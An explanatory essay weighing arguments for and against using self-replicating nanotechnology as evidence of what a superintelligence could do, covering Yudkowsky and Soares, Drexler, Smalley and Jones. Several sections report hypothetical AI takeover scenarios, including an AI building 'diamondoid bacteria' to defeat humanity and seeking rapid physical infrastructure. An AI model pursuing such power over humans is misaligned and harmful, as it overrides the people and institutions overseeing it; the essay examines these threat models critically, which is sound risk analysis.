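# Nanotechnology and self-replication as evidence for what a superintelligence could do: the arguments for and against

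## The argument and the ideas it rests on

Molecular nanotechnology is a proposed kind of manufacturing in which machines the size of molecules would build products, including copies of themselves, with atomic precision. Nobody has built such a machine. In *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology*, Umbrello and Baum (2018) wrote that the technology may not be feasible, but that it could affect society dramatically if it is.

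Some researchers who study AI risk use self-replicating nanotechnology to explain how a computer program could come to control the physical world. The program they have in mind is a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work. They argue that living cells are already tiny machines that copy themselves, so a superintelligence could design better ones, and a few of those would soon multiply into an industry. Critics doubt that cells are good evidence for machines so unlike cells. Others think the dispute matters less than it seems, because ordinary factories that copy themselves would have much the same effect.

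### Five claims

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a full recent statement of the argument in If Anyone Builds It's *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to their book on the dangers of superintelligence. It comes down to five claims:

1. Cells show that self-copying molecular machines are possible. Some algae are about a thousandth of a millimetre wide, run on sunlight and double their numbers in less than a day.
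2. Evolution left better designs unfound. Natural selection proceeds by small changes to existing organisms, and it builds mostly with protein, a weak material. Living things therefore fall well short of what physics allows.
3. A superintelligence could find the better designs mostly by thinking. It would still have to run experiments, but Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect the testing to take very long.
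4. Copies multiply exponentially. One machine makes two, two make four, and the size of the starting stock soon hardly matters.
5. A superintelligence could therefore gain physical power fast, starting from little equipment, and the first one to do so would have a decisive advantage over everyone else.

Few people dispute that cells copy themselves or that repeated copying leads to exponential growth. Most of the disagreement is over the claims about evolution and thinking, and the conclusion depends on both.

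### Ribosomes, proteins and bonds

The cell's main builder is the ribosome, a molecular machine that makes proteins from genetic instructions. A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules of about twenty kinds. DNA encodes the order of the amino acids in three-letter words. The cell copies the relevant stretch of DNA onto a strand of messenger RNA, and the ribosome moves along that strand.

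*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes the cycle by which a ribosome builds a protein. A carrier molecule with the right amino acid attached enters the ribosome and pairs with the next three letters of the RNA strand. The growing protein chain then detaches from the previous carrier and attaches to the new amino acid. The ribosome moves along by three letters, the empty carrier leaves, and the cycle repeats. In bacteria this happens 15 to 40 times a second, with about one error per 2,000 amino acids. A bacterial ribosome is about 20 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) across, and one bacterium contains around 20,000 of them.

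The finished chain folds into a particular shape, which determines what the protein does. Some proteins act as motors or struts. Others are enzymes, which bring about specific chemical reactions. Cells can use enzymes to make materials other than protein, such as the mineral in bone or the tough polymer in wood. A ribosome is programmable because it can make a different protein from a different strand of RNA without being changed itself.

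Two kinds of bond matter in the debate. In a covalent bond, atoms are held tightly together by sharing electrons. Covalent bonds link the amino acids along a protein chain, and in diamond they join each carbon atom to four others in a rigid lattice. Much weaker attractions, including the van der Waals forces between neighbouring molecules, are mainly what keep the chain folded and hold one protein to another. According to If Anyone Builds It, a single carbon–carbon bond has a strength of about half an attojoule (an attojoule is a billionth of a billionth of a joule), while the folding forces are at least ten times weaker and perhaps thousands of times weaker. This difference is why machines built more like diamond than like flesh appeal to proponents. They and their critics disagree about whether stiffness is really an advantage at the molecular scale.

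### Self-replication and exponential growth

A self-replicator is a system, whether a cell or a factory, that makes working copies of itself from materials around it. A ribosome is not a self-replicator, because its most important component is a kind of RNA that it cannot make. Other enzymes in the cell make that RNA, and ribosomes make those enzymes. The self-replicator is the whole cell, and Freitas and Merkle therefore call the ribosome the key component of a self-replicating system.

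Closure is the share of its own parts and inputs that a self-replicating system can make without outside supply. An alga has very high closure, since it needs only light, water, air and some dissolved minerals. A machine shop can make most of the parts for another machine shop, but it has to get the electronics from elsewhere.

How fast replicators spread depends on their doubling time, the time a population or an industry takes to double in size. A population that starts with N₀ members and doubles every T hours has N₀ × 2^(t/T) members after t hours, as long as no resource runs short. Ten doublings multiply the population by about a thousand, and thirty doublings multiply it by about a billion. A single cell one micrometre across weighs roughly a trillionth of a gram, and its descendants would need about 90 doublings to reach a billion tonnes. The algae that Yudkowsky and Soares have in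 mind mostly double every ten to twenty hours, so 90 doublings would take them between five and eleven weeks. At one doubling an hour, the rate Yudkowsky and Soares take from the engineer K. Eric Drexler's work on nanotechnology, 90 doublings would take less than four days.

Real algae don't keep growing at the rate the formula gives, because they run out of light or nutrients or get eaten. The formula applies only while supplies last, though a replicator that could use more kinds of raw material, or had fewer predators, could sustain that rate for longer. The formula also leaves out the time needed to make the first working replicator.

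### Four questions

Arguments about nanotechnology often fail to separate four questions: whether a machine is possible, how well it could perform, how long it would take to develop, and what equipment that would require. Answering one can leave the others unanswered. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky correctly calculated that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, but this did not show how long they would take to develop. The first rocket reached space 41 years later.

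Cells show that machines closely resembling cells are possible. Participants in the debate call this an existence proof, a real example showing that a thing can be done, as birds were for flight. There is no such example for stiff machines with atomic precision, and no agreement on whether they are possible. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy looked into the subject and found no generally accepted scientific proof or refutation. Most of the handful of specialists it interviewed thought some form of the technology was feasible in principle, though several doubted particular parts of it.

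A committee of the US National Academy of Sciences reviewed Drexler's calculations at the request of Congress and, according to Open Philanthropy, identified no specific technical flaw in them. But the committee also concluded that nobody could reliably predict the speeds, error rates and efficiencies that such manufacturing would eventually reach. So one can accept that the machines are possible without knowing whether they would outperform a bacterium.

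Estimates of development time vary widely. Drexler and Chris Phoenix, another advocate of the technology, told Open Philanthropy that a decade might be enough, given substantial investment and agreement on a route. The physicists Richard Jones and Philip Moriarty and the scientist Adam Marblestone all expected it to take longer. Those estimates were for human researchers. The researcher Ajeya Cotra has suggested that a vast population of superhuman AI systems would probably develop technologies on the order of molecular nanotechnology within a year or two. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes her forecast to illustrate its point that people have thought hard about how capable AIs might become but have seldom worked out how difficult any particular technology would be to build.

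Growth rates from biology cause the most confusion here. Fruit fly populations can double in days, and some writers infer from this how quickly an AI-run industry might grow. This is an analogical estimate, meaning an estimate of what a machine could do, or how fast, based on something judged to be like it. Epoch AI accepts the flies as proof that rapid doubling is possible but regards them as weak evidence about AI, because the inference depends on whether the two are really alike. Even a sound estimate of doubling time would cover only the spread of a finished machine, not the years of design and testing before it.

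Equipment gets the least attention of the four. Epoch AI wants forecasters to state how many AIs they are assuming, how fast those AIs run and what physical machinery they can use. The machinery can change the forecast a great deal. An AI in charge of thousands of automated laboratories could try many designs at once, while one that had to hire outside laboratories would have to wait for them, however fast it thought. The five-claim argument needs favourable answers to all four questions together, because it concludes that an AI could gain great power soon from a small start.

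### From self-copying automata to AI risk

In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out what a machine would need in order to copy itself. His design has a coded description of the machine, a constructor that can build whatever a description specifies, and a copier that duplicates the description without interpreting it and passes the copy to the offspring. He devised this scheme before anyone knew the structure of DNA, and cells turned out to divide the work in the same way, with ribosomes following the genetic instructions and other enzymes copying the DNA.

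Von Neumann modelled self-replication in two ways, and Sipper (2005), in *Book Review*, identifies two corresponding tracks in later research. One treats self-replication purely as a matter of information. Von Neumann's version was a cellular automaton, a grid of squares that change state by fixed rules according to the states of their neighbours. It showed that self-copying machines are logically possible, but not what to make them from. The first full implementation of the automaton, which Renato Nobili and Umberto Pesavento published in 1995, needs about 63 billion steps to make a copy. The other track deals with physical machinery. Von Neumann lectured on a physical model in 1948 and 1949, and Freitas and Merkle note that it reached a wider public through *Scientific American* in 1955.

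In a December 1959 lecture to the American Physical Society, published as *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom* (Feynman, 1960), Richard Feynman asked how small physics allows useful things to be. Allowing 100 atoms for each bit of information, he calculated that all the books in the world would fit into a speck of dust one two-hundredth of an inch wide. He knew this was a safe figure because DNA uses about 50 atoms per bit. He also imagined mechanical hands that would build smaller hands, which would build still smaller ones, until there were "a billion tiny factories" drilling and stamping in parallel. Feynman said he was describing what the laws of physics permit, and he expected problems at smaller scales, such as parts sticking together so that a nut would not fall off its bolt.

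In his popular 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, Drexler called ribosomes proof that molecular machines can be programmed to build complex molecules, and he proposed to reach more capable machines by first learning to design proteins. The book's central device was the assembler, which Freitas and Merkle compare to a factory shrunk to less than the size of a cell, with arms on the outside for building replicas of itself. His technical book of 1992, *Nanosystems*, analysed mechanosynthesis, which means building a structure by mechanically moving atoms or small molecules to chosen places, where they bond. It used exploratory engineering, which means working out from known physics what a technology that cannot yet be built could do. One of its results was a production system that could double its own capital stock in under three hours. Drexler has told Open Philanthropy that he considers his analysis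 of the free-moving assemblers of 1986 more uncertain than his later work on what he calls atomically precise manufacturing. In a later edition of *Engines of Creation*, he blamed a misreading of the book for making the subject taboo in the United States for a decade.

Meanwhile, writers on catastrophic risk were discussing nanotechnology and AI side by side as dangers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named both as radically transforming technologies in *Existential Risks* (2002). *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (Yudkowsky, 2008) then described how one might lead to the other. Yudkowsky argued that a fast-thinking AI would first want "rapid infrastructure", a way to act on the outside world on a large scale and at something like its own speed. Molecular nanotechnology suited this purpose because its basic operations are fast and atoms are a ready supply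 of identical, precise parts. He sketched a route to it through existing biotechnology that would take about a week once the AI could predict how proteins fold. For a mind running a million times faster than a human one, a week would be about 19,000 years of thought. He presented the sketch as his own speculation and added that a cleverer mind might find a better way.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the wider argument to many more readers. According to the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 8*, the book's chapter on the powers that intelligence confers opens by attributing humanity's dominance over other animals to a slightly expanded set of mental abilities. If that slight advantage gave humans so much power, a much larger one might give a superintelligence far more. The computer scientist Ernest Davis criticised the claim about human dominance in a review of the book.

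Some people who worried about AI also doubted that nanotechnology was a good example. *For FAI*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, objects to having "all the physics swept under the rug" whenever molecular nanotechnology comes up. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, still lists nanotechnology among the destructive technologies that rapid AI progress could bring, along with bioweapons and drone swarms.

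### Three positions

Yudkowsky and Soares hold that living cells set a minimum for what is possible. They think a good enough designer could build machines far better than cells, and that a superintelligence would probably be good enough to do so quickly.

The sceptics hold that cells are poor evidence for rigid nanomachines, which would have to work quite differently. Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, was Drexler's best-known critic, and Jones has argued that soft, cell-like machinery is unlikely to lead to rigid machinery. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies such doubts to the AI argument. It uses "diamondoid" as nanotechnology's proponents do, to mean any very stiff and strongly bonded material, whereas chemists use the word for a family of cage-shaped hydrocarbons.

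The third view is that self-copying factories of ordinary size would be enough. *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right*, another forum post, defends this view and cites Carl Feynman's estimate that self-copying robotic factories could double in number about every five weeks.

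## The case that living cells set a minimum for what is possible

In If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares call living cells a "lower bound" on what is possible. If cells are only a lower bound, then there are much better designs that evolution has not found in billions of years. They spend most of their argument explaining how that could happen.

### Earlier versions

Cells had a smaller part in the version of the argument in Yudkowsky's (2008) chapter on AI and global risk. He argued mainly from speed, claiming that a fast-thinking AI would not have to wait for slow hands and slow machines, although people tend to assume it would. Interactions between molecules take trillionths of a second or less, and Drexler had analysed molecular manipulators that would complete over a million operations a second. Yudkowsky's example of biology falling short of physical limits was the brain. By his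 figures, each signal that crosses a synapse, the junction between two neurons, dissipates about 15,000 attojoules, more than a million times the theoretical minimum for a simple irreversible computation. Living things entered the scenario mostly as a starting point, because the AI's first crude tools would be made of protein.

Yudkowsky repeated the scenario in 2022, in a long list of reasons to expect that advanced AI would kill everyone. It now ended with "diamondoid bacteria", which would run on sunlight and take their carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen from the air. He called this his lower-bound model of how a powerful AI could defeat humanity. A cell is a lower bound because it exists, whereas this scenario is one only in the sense that a superintelligence could always choose a better plan. Yudkowsky based it on published analyses of nanotechnology that nobody has built. In the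 supplement to the 2025 book, he and Soares rely more on living things, which makes their argument stronger.

Yudkowsky has also mostly replaced "diamondoid" with "covalently bonded", because the older word led people to object that nobody knows how to build diamond lattices mechanically. The new phrase commits him to less, since it covers any machine with parts held in place by strong bonds, including some that might look a lot like biology.

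### What cells already do

An alga needs no factory, fuel supply or operator, and one recently developed strain copies itself in just over two hours. The raw materials can be ordinary too, since trees build most of their wood from carbon they take from the air.

Cells also contain moving parts. The enzyme ATP synthase makes most of the ATP that carries energy around the cell, and it has a rotor that turns like a water wheel as protons flow through. Bacteria swim by spinning a propeller with a molecular motor. Kinesin, a protein that hauls cargo along fibres inside neurons and other cells, takes up to 200 steps a second.

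The ribosome matters most to the argument because it builds according to instructions. It is much the same across all living things, so bacteria, fruit flies and porcupines make very different bodies with nearly the same machine. Yudkowsky has called ribosomes "general assemblers". A physicist who criticised his chemistry objected that ribosomes only link amino acids into proteins.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer this kind of objection with the examples of bone and wood. To make bone, cells lay down a scaffold of the protein collagen, and other proteins help calcium and phosphate crystallise on it. To make wood, plants use enzymes to produce small molecules that link up into lignin, a polymer with many covalent cross-links. Neither bone mineral nor lignin is a protein, but cells make both using proteins that ribosomes built. A designer who could choose the proteins freely might therefore use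 ribosomes to make tools that could make things no ribosome could make directly.

This is good evidence that protein machinery can produce hard materials, but weaker evidence that it could produce atomically precise machines. Bone mineral grows as crystals do, and the units of lignin join largely at random once enzymes have activated them. Neither process puts individual atoms in chosen places. Yudkowsky and Soares think it "almost certainly possible" for a genome to produce tiny manipulators that would do so. They argue that such manipulators are absent from nature because half a manipulator arm is of no use to an organism.

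Cells also provide little evidence that nanotechnology could be very fast. A ribosome adds at most about 40 amino acids a second, and the manipulators in Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter would work about 25,000 times faster. The fastest enzymes carry out around a million reactions a second, but each repeats one simple reaction and takes no instructions.

### Why evolution might have missed better designs

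Yudkowsky and Soares give three reasons why natural selection misses good designs: it is slow, it can only modify what already exists, and it has great trouble making several changes at once.

The slowness is easy to calculate. Suppose a useful mutation appears in one member of a population of N, and its carriers leave a fraction s more offspring than the others do. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers then grows by a factor of about 1 + s in each generation. It starts at about 1/N, when there is one carrier, and ends at about N, when there is one non-carrier left, so it has to grow by a factor of N² in all. For small s, this takes

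t ≈ 2 ln(N) / s generations.

An advantage of 3% is large for a single mutation. In a population of 100,000, such a mutation would take 2 × 11.513 / 0.03, or 768 generations, to spread. It also has only about a 6% chance (2s) of spreading, since most new mutations die out by bad luck while they are still rare. For a population of one million, *If Anyone Builds It* gives 2,763 generations, but that is the answer for an advantage of 1%. At 3% the formula gives about 921. The error makes evolution look three times too slow in that example, although 921 human generations are still about 23,000 years.

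Selection also has to remove the harmful mutations that copying errors add in every generation. A population stays healthy only if carriers die or fail to reproduce about as fast as new errors appear. Sexual reproduction makes this easier, because it can combine several harmful mutations in one individual, whose death removes them together. Even so, Yudkowsky and Soares say that a species under strong selection for one trait tends to lose others. Their example is humans, who lost many genes for smell while selection was favouring intelligence.

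All this applies much better to giraffes and humans than to microbes, which the argument is mainly about. In a well-mixed population of a trillion algae, a mutation with a 3% advantage would need about 1,840 generations to take over. At ten to twenty hours per generation, that is two to four years, and life is at least 3.5 billion years old. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves exempt very ancient features from the charge of hasty design. The ribosome is one of the most ancient, so any flaws in it can hardly be due to a lack of time.

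Evolution can only modify existing designs, which is a more general restriction. Every new feature begins as a copying error in an old one, so selection cannot scrap a poor layout and start again. In fish, the nerve that became the giraffe's recurrent laryngeal nerve ran straight from the brain to the gills. As necks lengthened, the nerve stayed looped around a large artery near the heart. In a giraffe it now runs about fifteen feet, down the neck and back up, and its signals take ten to twenty times longer than they need to. In the vertebrate eye, the nerves lie in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave through a hole that creates a blind spot. Octopus eyes evolved separately and have the nerves behind those cells.

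One critic maintains that the layout of the vertebrate retina is in fact optimal, and that people who think they have found a flaw in an evolved design are usually wrong. The giraffe's nerve is harder to defend, but it does the animal little harm. It shows that small inefficiencies can survive natural selection, not that large ones have survived in the basic machinery of the cell.

The difficulty with simultaneous changes is the most important of the three for nanotechnology. If a device needs five genes, and each is present in a tenth of the population, only one individual in 100,000 will have them all. Even an enormously useful combination would almost never spread, because it would break up in the next generation. Selection can build complicated things only if each step brings an advantage. A wheel and its bearing are useless without each other, and biologists know of only three cases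 in which evolution produced a freely rotating wheel: ATP synthase, the bacterial flagellum and the similar flagellum of archaea, another group of single-celled organisms. Nearly all life depends on ATP synthase, so Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that wheels are rare because they are hard to reach by small steps, not because they are useless.

The wheels could also support the opposite conclusion. All three are molecular machines with many parts, at the scale that matters here, and evolution found them. They suggest that microbes, with their huge numbers and short generations, can evolve designs that look out of reach. The narrower claim that selection will miss devices that need many new parts at once and have no useful half-finished form still seems right, and a programmable manipulator arm may well be such a device. But that claim does not establish how many of the missing devices would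 work, or how hard they would be for a designer to make.

Yudkowsky and Soares cite human engineering as evidence that the designs evolution missed can be very good. Aircraft carry ten thousand times as much as the strongest birds and fly more than ten times as fast as the fastest. Transistors switch tens of millions of times faster than neurons. These comparisons show that evolution left a great deal undone, but in each one a machine beats organisms at a single task. Aircraft don't grow from eggs or feed themselves, and the argument about nanotechnology requires a machine that beats cells while also replicating itself, which is what cells do best.

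### Is protein weak?

Yudkowsky and Soares add that living things are made of a poor material. They compare the forces that hold a folded protein in shape to static cling, and contrast them with the bonds in diamond and iron. The table gives approximate energies per mole of bonds (6 × 10²³ bonds) and per bond.

| Bond or force | Kilojoules per mole | Attojoules each |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon–carbon, in diamond | 357 | 0.59 |
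| Sulphur–sulphur, in hair and nails | 240 | 0.4 |
| Iron–iron, in solid iron | 104 | 0.17 |
| Hydrogen bond | 10–30 | 0.02–0.05 |
| Van der Waals attraction | 0.4–4 | 0.0007–0.007 |

Iron has a bond energy of roughly 0.17 attojoules, about a third of the figure in If Anyone Builds It, which gives iron about half an attojoule per bond, the same as carbon. Separating a mole of solid iron into single atoms takes about 415 kilojoules, or 0.69 attojoules per atom. Each atom has eight nearest neighbours and two atoms share each bond, so there are four bonds per atom. The same calculation for diamond, with 715 kilojoules per mole and two bonds per atom, gives 0.59 attojoules per bond, which supports the book's figure for carbon. Atoms in a metal share their electrons with the whole crystal, so a figure per bond is only a rough guide for iron. With this correction, the covalent bonds along a protein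 chain are stronger than the bonds in iron, yet steel is far stronger than flesh, so bond energy alone does not determine how strong a material is.

The claim about folding holds up well. A typical protein is only about 20 to 60 kilojoules per mole more stable folded than unfolded. That difference is smaller than the energy of a single carbon–carbon bond, and moderate heat can unfold the protein.

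Yudkowsky and Soares think this weakness helped proteins evolve. When weak forces determine a molecule's shape, a small change in the chain often gives a slightly different shape that still works, so selection can improve it gradually. In a tightly bonded molecule, a random change is more likely to produce something useless. If they are right, life uses floppy materials because evolution could improve them through small random changes, and a designer who did not depend on such changes could choose other materials.

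The objection to this is that proteins are themselves full of covalent bonds. Yudkowsky has often said that van der Waals forces hold them together *instead of* covalent bonds, but the physicist who objected to his account of ribosomes pointed out that this is false. By the physicist's rough count, about nine in ten bonds are covalent even in a folded sheet of protein, and the rest are hydrogen bonds, which are stronger than van der Waals attractions. Some proteins also have covalent sulphur links that hold the folds in place.

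Yudkowsky replied that a structure breaks at its weakest point, so steel beams joined with sticky tape are only as strong as the tape. A protein engineer agreed that "static cling" was wrong as literal chemistry but thought it captured something important. The engineer expected a protein-like molecule whose shape depended on covalent bonds to work over a wider range of temperatures and in many more liquids than ordinary proteins.

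The reply explains why flesh is easy to cut, but it works less well for the materials that organisms use when they need strength. An organic chemist noted that in collagen and keratin, the protein of hair and nails, covalent chains run continuously along the direction of the load. Each chain also sticks to its neighbours at many points, so pulling one out can take more force than snapping it. Yudkowsky concedes that the bonds in bone mineral are about as strong as those in diamond, and he attributes bone's weakness to irregularities and fault lines.

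Strength also has more than one meaning. Diamond is much harder than bone and withstands a far greater steady load, but it is brittle. On the usual scale of resistance to cracking, ordinary diamond scores about 2. Bone starts between 2 and 4 and can reach 20 as small fractures deflect a crack. Engineers have made special forms of diamond that score above 26, so the brittleness is avoidable. Another physicist in the discussion guessed that the best possible carbon composite would beat bone, tooth and spider silk by less than a factor of ten. Bond energies differ by factors of dozens or hundreds, so comparing them greatly exaggerates the likely improvement.

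Weak bonds are also useful. Enzymes bind molecules weakly and release them after the reaction, and cells can break down a damaged protein and reuse the pieces. Critics of Drexler's rigid machines emphasize this. The weakness of protein shows at most that tougher molecular parts are possible, not that a replicator made from them would copy itself better.

### A red blood cell on paper

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate how far a design might exceed biology with an artificial red blood cell that Robert Freitas, later a co-author of *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, designed in 1998. A natural red blood cell is about seven micrometres wide and carries oxygen on some 280 million molecules of haemoglobin. Freitas proposed a pressure vessel one micrometre wide, with walls of diamond or corundum, a very hard crystal of aluminium oxide. He calculated that it could withstand 100,000 atmospheres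 and specified a pressure of only 1,000, a hundredfold margin of safety.

At that pressure the device would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as the same volume of natural red cells. Each device would do roughly the work of a natural cell more than a hundred times its size, and a person with enough of these devices could go without breathing for about four hours. Freitas also considered how the device would draw power from glucose in the blood, how it would sense its surroundings, and whether it would sink. A tiny computer made of sliding rods would control it.

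Engineers know how strong diamond is and how gases behave under pressure, so a diamond vessel of that size could surely hold much more oxygen than haemoglobin does. It is much less certain that the body would tolerate the device. Freitas assumed it would because doctors already use diamond-like coatings on some implants, but a coated implant is very different from loose particles throughout the bloodstream. The design also includes no method for making the vessel, let alone for fitting pumps and a computer inside it.

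Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the exact design might well fail. They argue that a thousand bad designs do not matter if one good one exists, just as the many useless flying machines of earlier centuries did not make aircraft impossible. That is a fair answer to anyone who says that haemoglobin is the best possible oxygen carrier. But as a comparison between technology and life, the example makes the machine look better than it is, because the body makes about two million red cells every second out of food and clears away the old ones, whereas Freitas's device does not have to make anything.

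Feynman's estimate that all the world's books would fit into a speck of dust is the best precedent for this kind of reasoning. Memory chips have since moved much closer to the storage density he described, but they have not reached it. By the numbers in If Anyone Builds It, a two-terabyte memory card holds a 57th as much information as Feynman's speck and takes up a block nearly five times as wide. If the block is a cube, the card stores information about 6,000 times less densely than the speck. Feynman was right about what physics allows, but more than sixty years later DNA still stores information more densely than memory chips do.

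### How close cells run to physical limits

A further objection is that evolution is a superb designer of cells, even if it may be a clumsy designer of giraffes. One writer on AI argues that cells are close to Pareto optimal, meaning that no redesign could improve them in one respect without making them worse in another. If so, no machine could do everything a cell does while working much faster and using much less energy, and nanotechnology would amount to genetic engineering.

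This argument starts from Landauer's limit, the least heat that a physical system must give off when it erases one bit of information. The limit is kT ln 2, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, or about 0.003 attojoules at room temperature. The same limit applies to copying, because writing new information overwrites whatever was there before. A bacterium that assembles a copy of itself from loose molecules is in effect writing a great deal of information into matter, and it must give off at least this much heat for every bit.

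*Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, uses about 1.4 × 10⁻¹³ watts and in one estimate takes 2,400 seconds to copy itself, so each copy takes about 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ joules. At Landauer's limit, that is enough energy to erase about 10¹¹ bits. Estimates of the information in a bacterial cell range from 10¹¹ to 10¹³ bits. At the lowest estimate, the bacterium seems to be working close to the limit. The higher estimates would put it well past the limit, which strongly suggests that they are too high.

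Another participant in the discussion replied that the figure of 10¹¹ bits was too high, because the calculation behind it specifies where every atom goes, while a bacterium can work perfectly well with many of its atoms in slightly different places. The defender of the argument agreed that it was too high, perhaps by a factor of ten or somewhat more. The genome of *E. coli* has about 4.6 million letters, or about nine million bits, which is ten thousand times fewer than 10¹¹. The information required for a copy must lie somewhere between these two figures, and the room for improvement depends on where.

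In 2013 the physicist Jeremy England derived, without counting atoms, the minimum heat that any self-replicator must release, given its growth rate, its durability and the change in its internal entropy. *E. coli* released a little over five times this minimum, and England expected a more accurate calculation to narrow the gap. His result is the best evidence for the objection because it applies to a whole organism and rules out a replicator that has the same growth rate, durability and internal order but uses a hundredth of the energy.

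In theory, the individual steps leave more room for improvement. Breaking down one molecule of ATP releases nearly 30 times Landauer's minimum. The defender of cells answered that the minimum applies only to operations that may fail often, and that reliable ones must use more energy. The biomedical engineering student who raised the factor of 30 was about 75% confident that nobody could find a way to copy DNA into RNA with substantially less energy. But the student thought this did not matter much, because a machine for making fuel would not need to do everything a bacterium does and could be far better at that one job.

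A machine might also improve on a cell in ways other than using less energy per copy. England's result does not limit how much pressure a shell can withstand or which materials a machine can digest, and it allows a replicator to grow faster by using more energy, as long as it can collect that energy. Living things are less efficient than existing machines at capturing sunlight. Plants and algae usually store no more than a few per cent of the sunlight that falls on them, while an ordinary solar panel turns about a fifth of it into electricity, although the panel is made in a factory and an alga has to build its own equipment for capturing light.

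## The case that cells are poor evidence for rigid nanomachines

The machines that Drexler described in *Nanosystems* have stiff, dry parts that move along fixed paths, whereas a cell's parts are soft and wet and mostly meet by chance. Sceptics argue that cells therefore provide no evidence that such machines would work. Some also argue that physics at very small scales favours the cell's way of working.

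### Stiff machines and soft ones

The factory in *Nanosystems* takes in a solution of simple molecules. Rotors with sockets that each fit one kind of molecule pick out the ones the factory needs and carry them through a wall into a vacuum. Inside, belts carry reactive fragments past one another and press them together at fixed points, as a bottling line presses caps onto bottles. Arms about 100 nanometres long, each containing about four million atoms, do the less repetitive jobs. Larger machines then join the resulting small blocks into bigger ones, until the product is large enough to hold. The factory is built from the same stiff solids it makes, so it could also make the parts for another factory.

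Stiffness matters because heat shakes everything at this scale. A part jiggles around its intended position by a typical distance

σ = √(kT / s),

where s is the stiffness of the part and whatever holds it, and k and T are Boltzmann's constant and the temperature, as before. With a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre, a typical value for Drexler's designs, σ is about 0.02 nanometres at room temperature. The bond between two carbon atoms is about 0.15 nanometres long. Suppose that a miss of 0.1 nanometres is enough to spoil a reaction. In any one direction, the stiff arm would miss by that much about once in a million attempts. An arm a hundred times softer would jiggle ten times as far and miss more than half the time.

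Most of the machinery in a cell is too soft to position molecules that precisely, but it rarely needs to. Random motion carries a typical protein across a bacterium in a few hundredths of a second, without a track or fuel. When the right molecule bumps into an enzyme, it fits into a pocket where many weak attractions hold it in place, while the wrong molecules drift away. The ribosome gets its amino acids in a similar way. Carrier molecules of every kind collide with it at random, and usually only the right one stays. So although the ribosome follows instructions, it does not steer its building blocks into place with a rigid arm, the way Drexler's machines would.

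Proponents call the stiff solids in these designs "diamondoid", but chemists use the word differently, which has caused a good deal of confusion. The chemists' meaning dates from the 1960s, and its simplest example is the hydrocarbon adamantane. Proponents also apply the word to carbon nanotubes, silicon carbide and even sapphire, which contains no carbon. The pseudonymous computational physicist titotal complained in *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* that this usage would annoy materials scientists. One reader of the post pointed out that glass also seems to qualify, in which case "diamondoid" microbes already exist, because diatoms, a kind of alga, live in glassy shells.

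### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Smalley, who won a Nobel Prize for discovering football-shaped carbon molecules, criticized Drexler's machines in *Scientific American* in September 2001. He argued that a machine could not put every atom in its place without what he called "magic fingers". The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that Drexler co-founded, quotes this passage in its account of the dispute.

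Smalley argued that a machine's fingers would be too fat and too sticky to build molecules atom by atom. When a chemical bond forms, the atoms around it move too, so the machine would have to control perhaps a dozen atoms at once, with a finger for each. Because the fingers are also made of atoms, that many would not fit into a space about a nanometre wide. An atom bonded to a finger firmly enough to be carried would also often stay stuck when the machine tried to release it.

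In April 2003, Drexler answered in an open letter published by the Foresight Institute. He wrote that the machines he had proposed "neither have nor need" such fingers, any more than enzymes and ribosomes do. A tool in his designs holds one reactive fragment by an ordinary chemical bond and brings it to the right spot. The surrounding atoms need no fingers to hold them because they are already bonded into solid structures. Once the fragment is close enough, the reaction happens by itself. The designer has to choose a tool whose bond to the fragment will break first when the tool pulls back.

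The exchange continued that December in the magazine *Chemical & Engineering News*, and is reprinted as C&EN's *Drexler Smalley Debate*. Smalley now accepted that an assembler could do precise chemistry with something like enzymes or ribosomes. The Kurzweil Library's *Drexler vs. Smalley on molecular assembly*, an account sympathetic to Drexler, emphasizes this concession. But Smalley argued that enzymes work in water, so a machine that used them could make only the sorts of things that organisms make, which don't include steel or silicon chips. Drexler replied that his factories contained no enzymes and that chemists run many reactions without water. The following June, in a letter reprinted in Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, he wrote that some scientists endorsed Smalley's conclusion but none would endorse the claim that controlled synthesis requires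 water.

Drexler had the stronger argument about water, since industrial chemists make many things in other liquids, in gases and on dry surfaces. But Smalley's concession also weakened the case from biology. Cells are good evidence that enzyme-like tools can work, but the range of products such tools can make may not go far beyond what enzymes can make. Dry, rigid tools could make a much wider range, but no living thing demonstrates that they work.

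The 2006 National Academies review, *A Matter of Size*, left the question open. The committee declined to predict speeds and error rates, and concluded that nobody could yet identify the research paths that might lead to systems far more capable than living ones. It recommended funding researchers who could back up the theoretical models with experiments.

### The case for softness

Jones's book *Soft Machines* (2004) makes a broader objection than Smalley's. Jones accepts that cells prove some kind of powerful nanotechnology is possible. But he thinks Drexler drew the wrong lesson from them by shrinking the engineering of large machines, even though small things behave very differently.

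Three differences matter most. Water is extremely thick to something very small, so a bacterium that stops swimming coasts for less than the width of an atom. The surrounding molecules constantly knock parts about. Surfaces also stick to one another strongly, because a small object has a lot of surface for its weight. An engineer who wants to build tiny gears and bearings has to overcome all three problems.

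Cells make use of the same conditions. Random collisions carry molecules to enzymes and help drive molecular motors, which change shape as they bind and release their fuel. Stickiness lets a protein chain fold without help and finished proteins assemble into larger structures. One commenter on *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* described such designs as "going with the grain" of physics at that scale.

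Jones has also raised problems with Drexler's particular designs. The atoms at the surface of a small piece of diamond may rearrange themselves, so a gear might not keep the shape it was designed to have. Friction between stiff parts moving at high speed might waste more energy than the designs allow. And a factory that needs a perfectly clean interior still has to bring in fuel and raw materials from outside, which could contaminate it.

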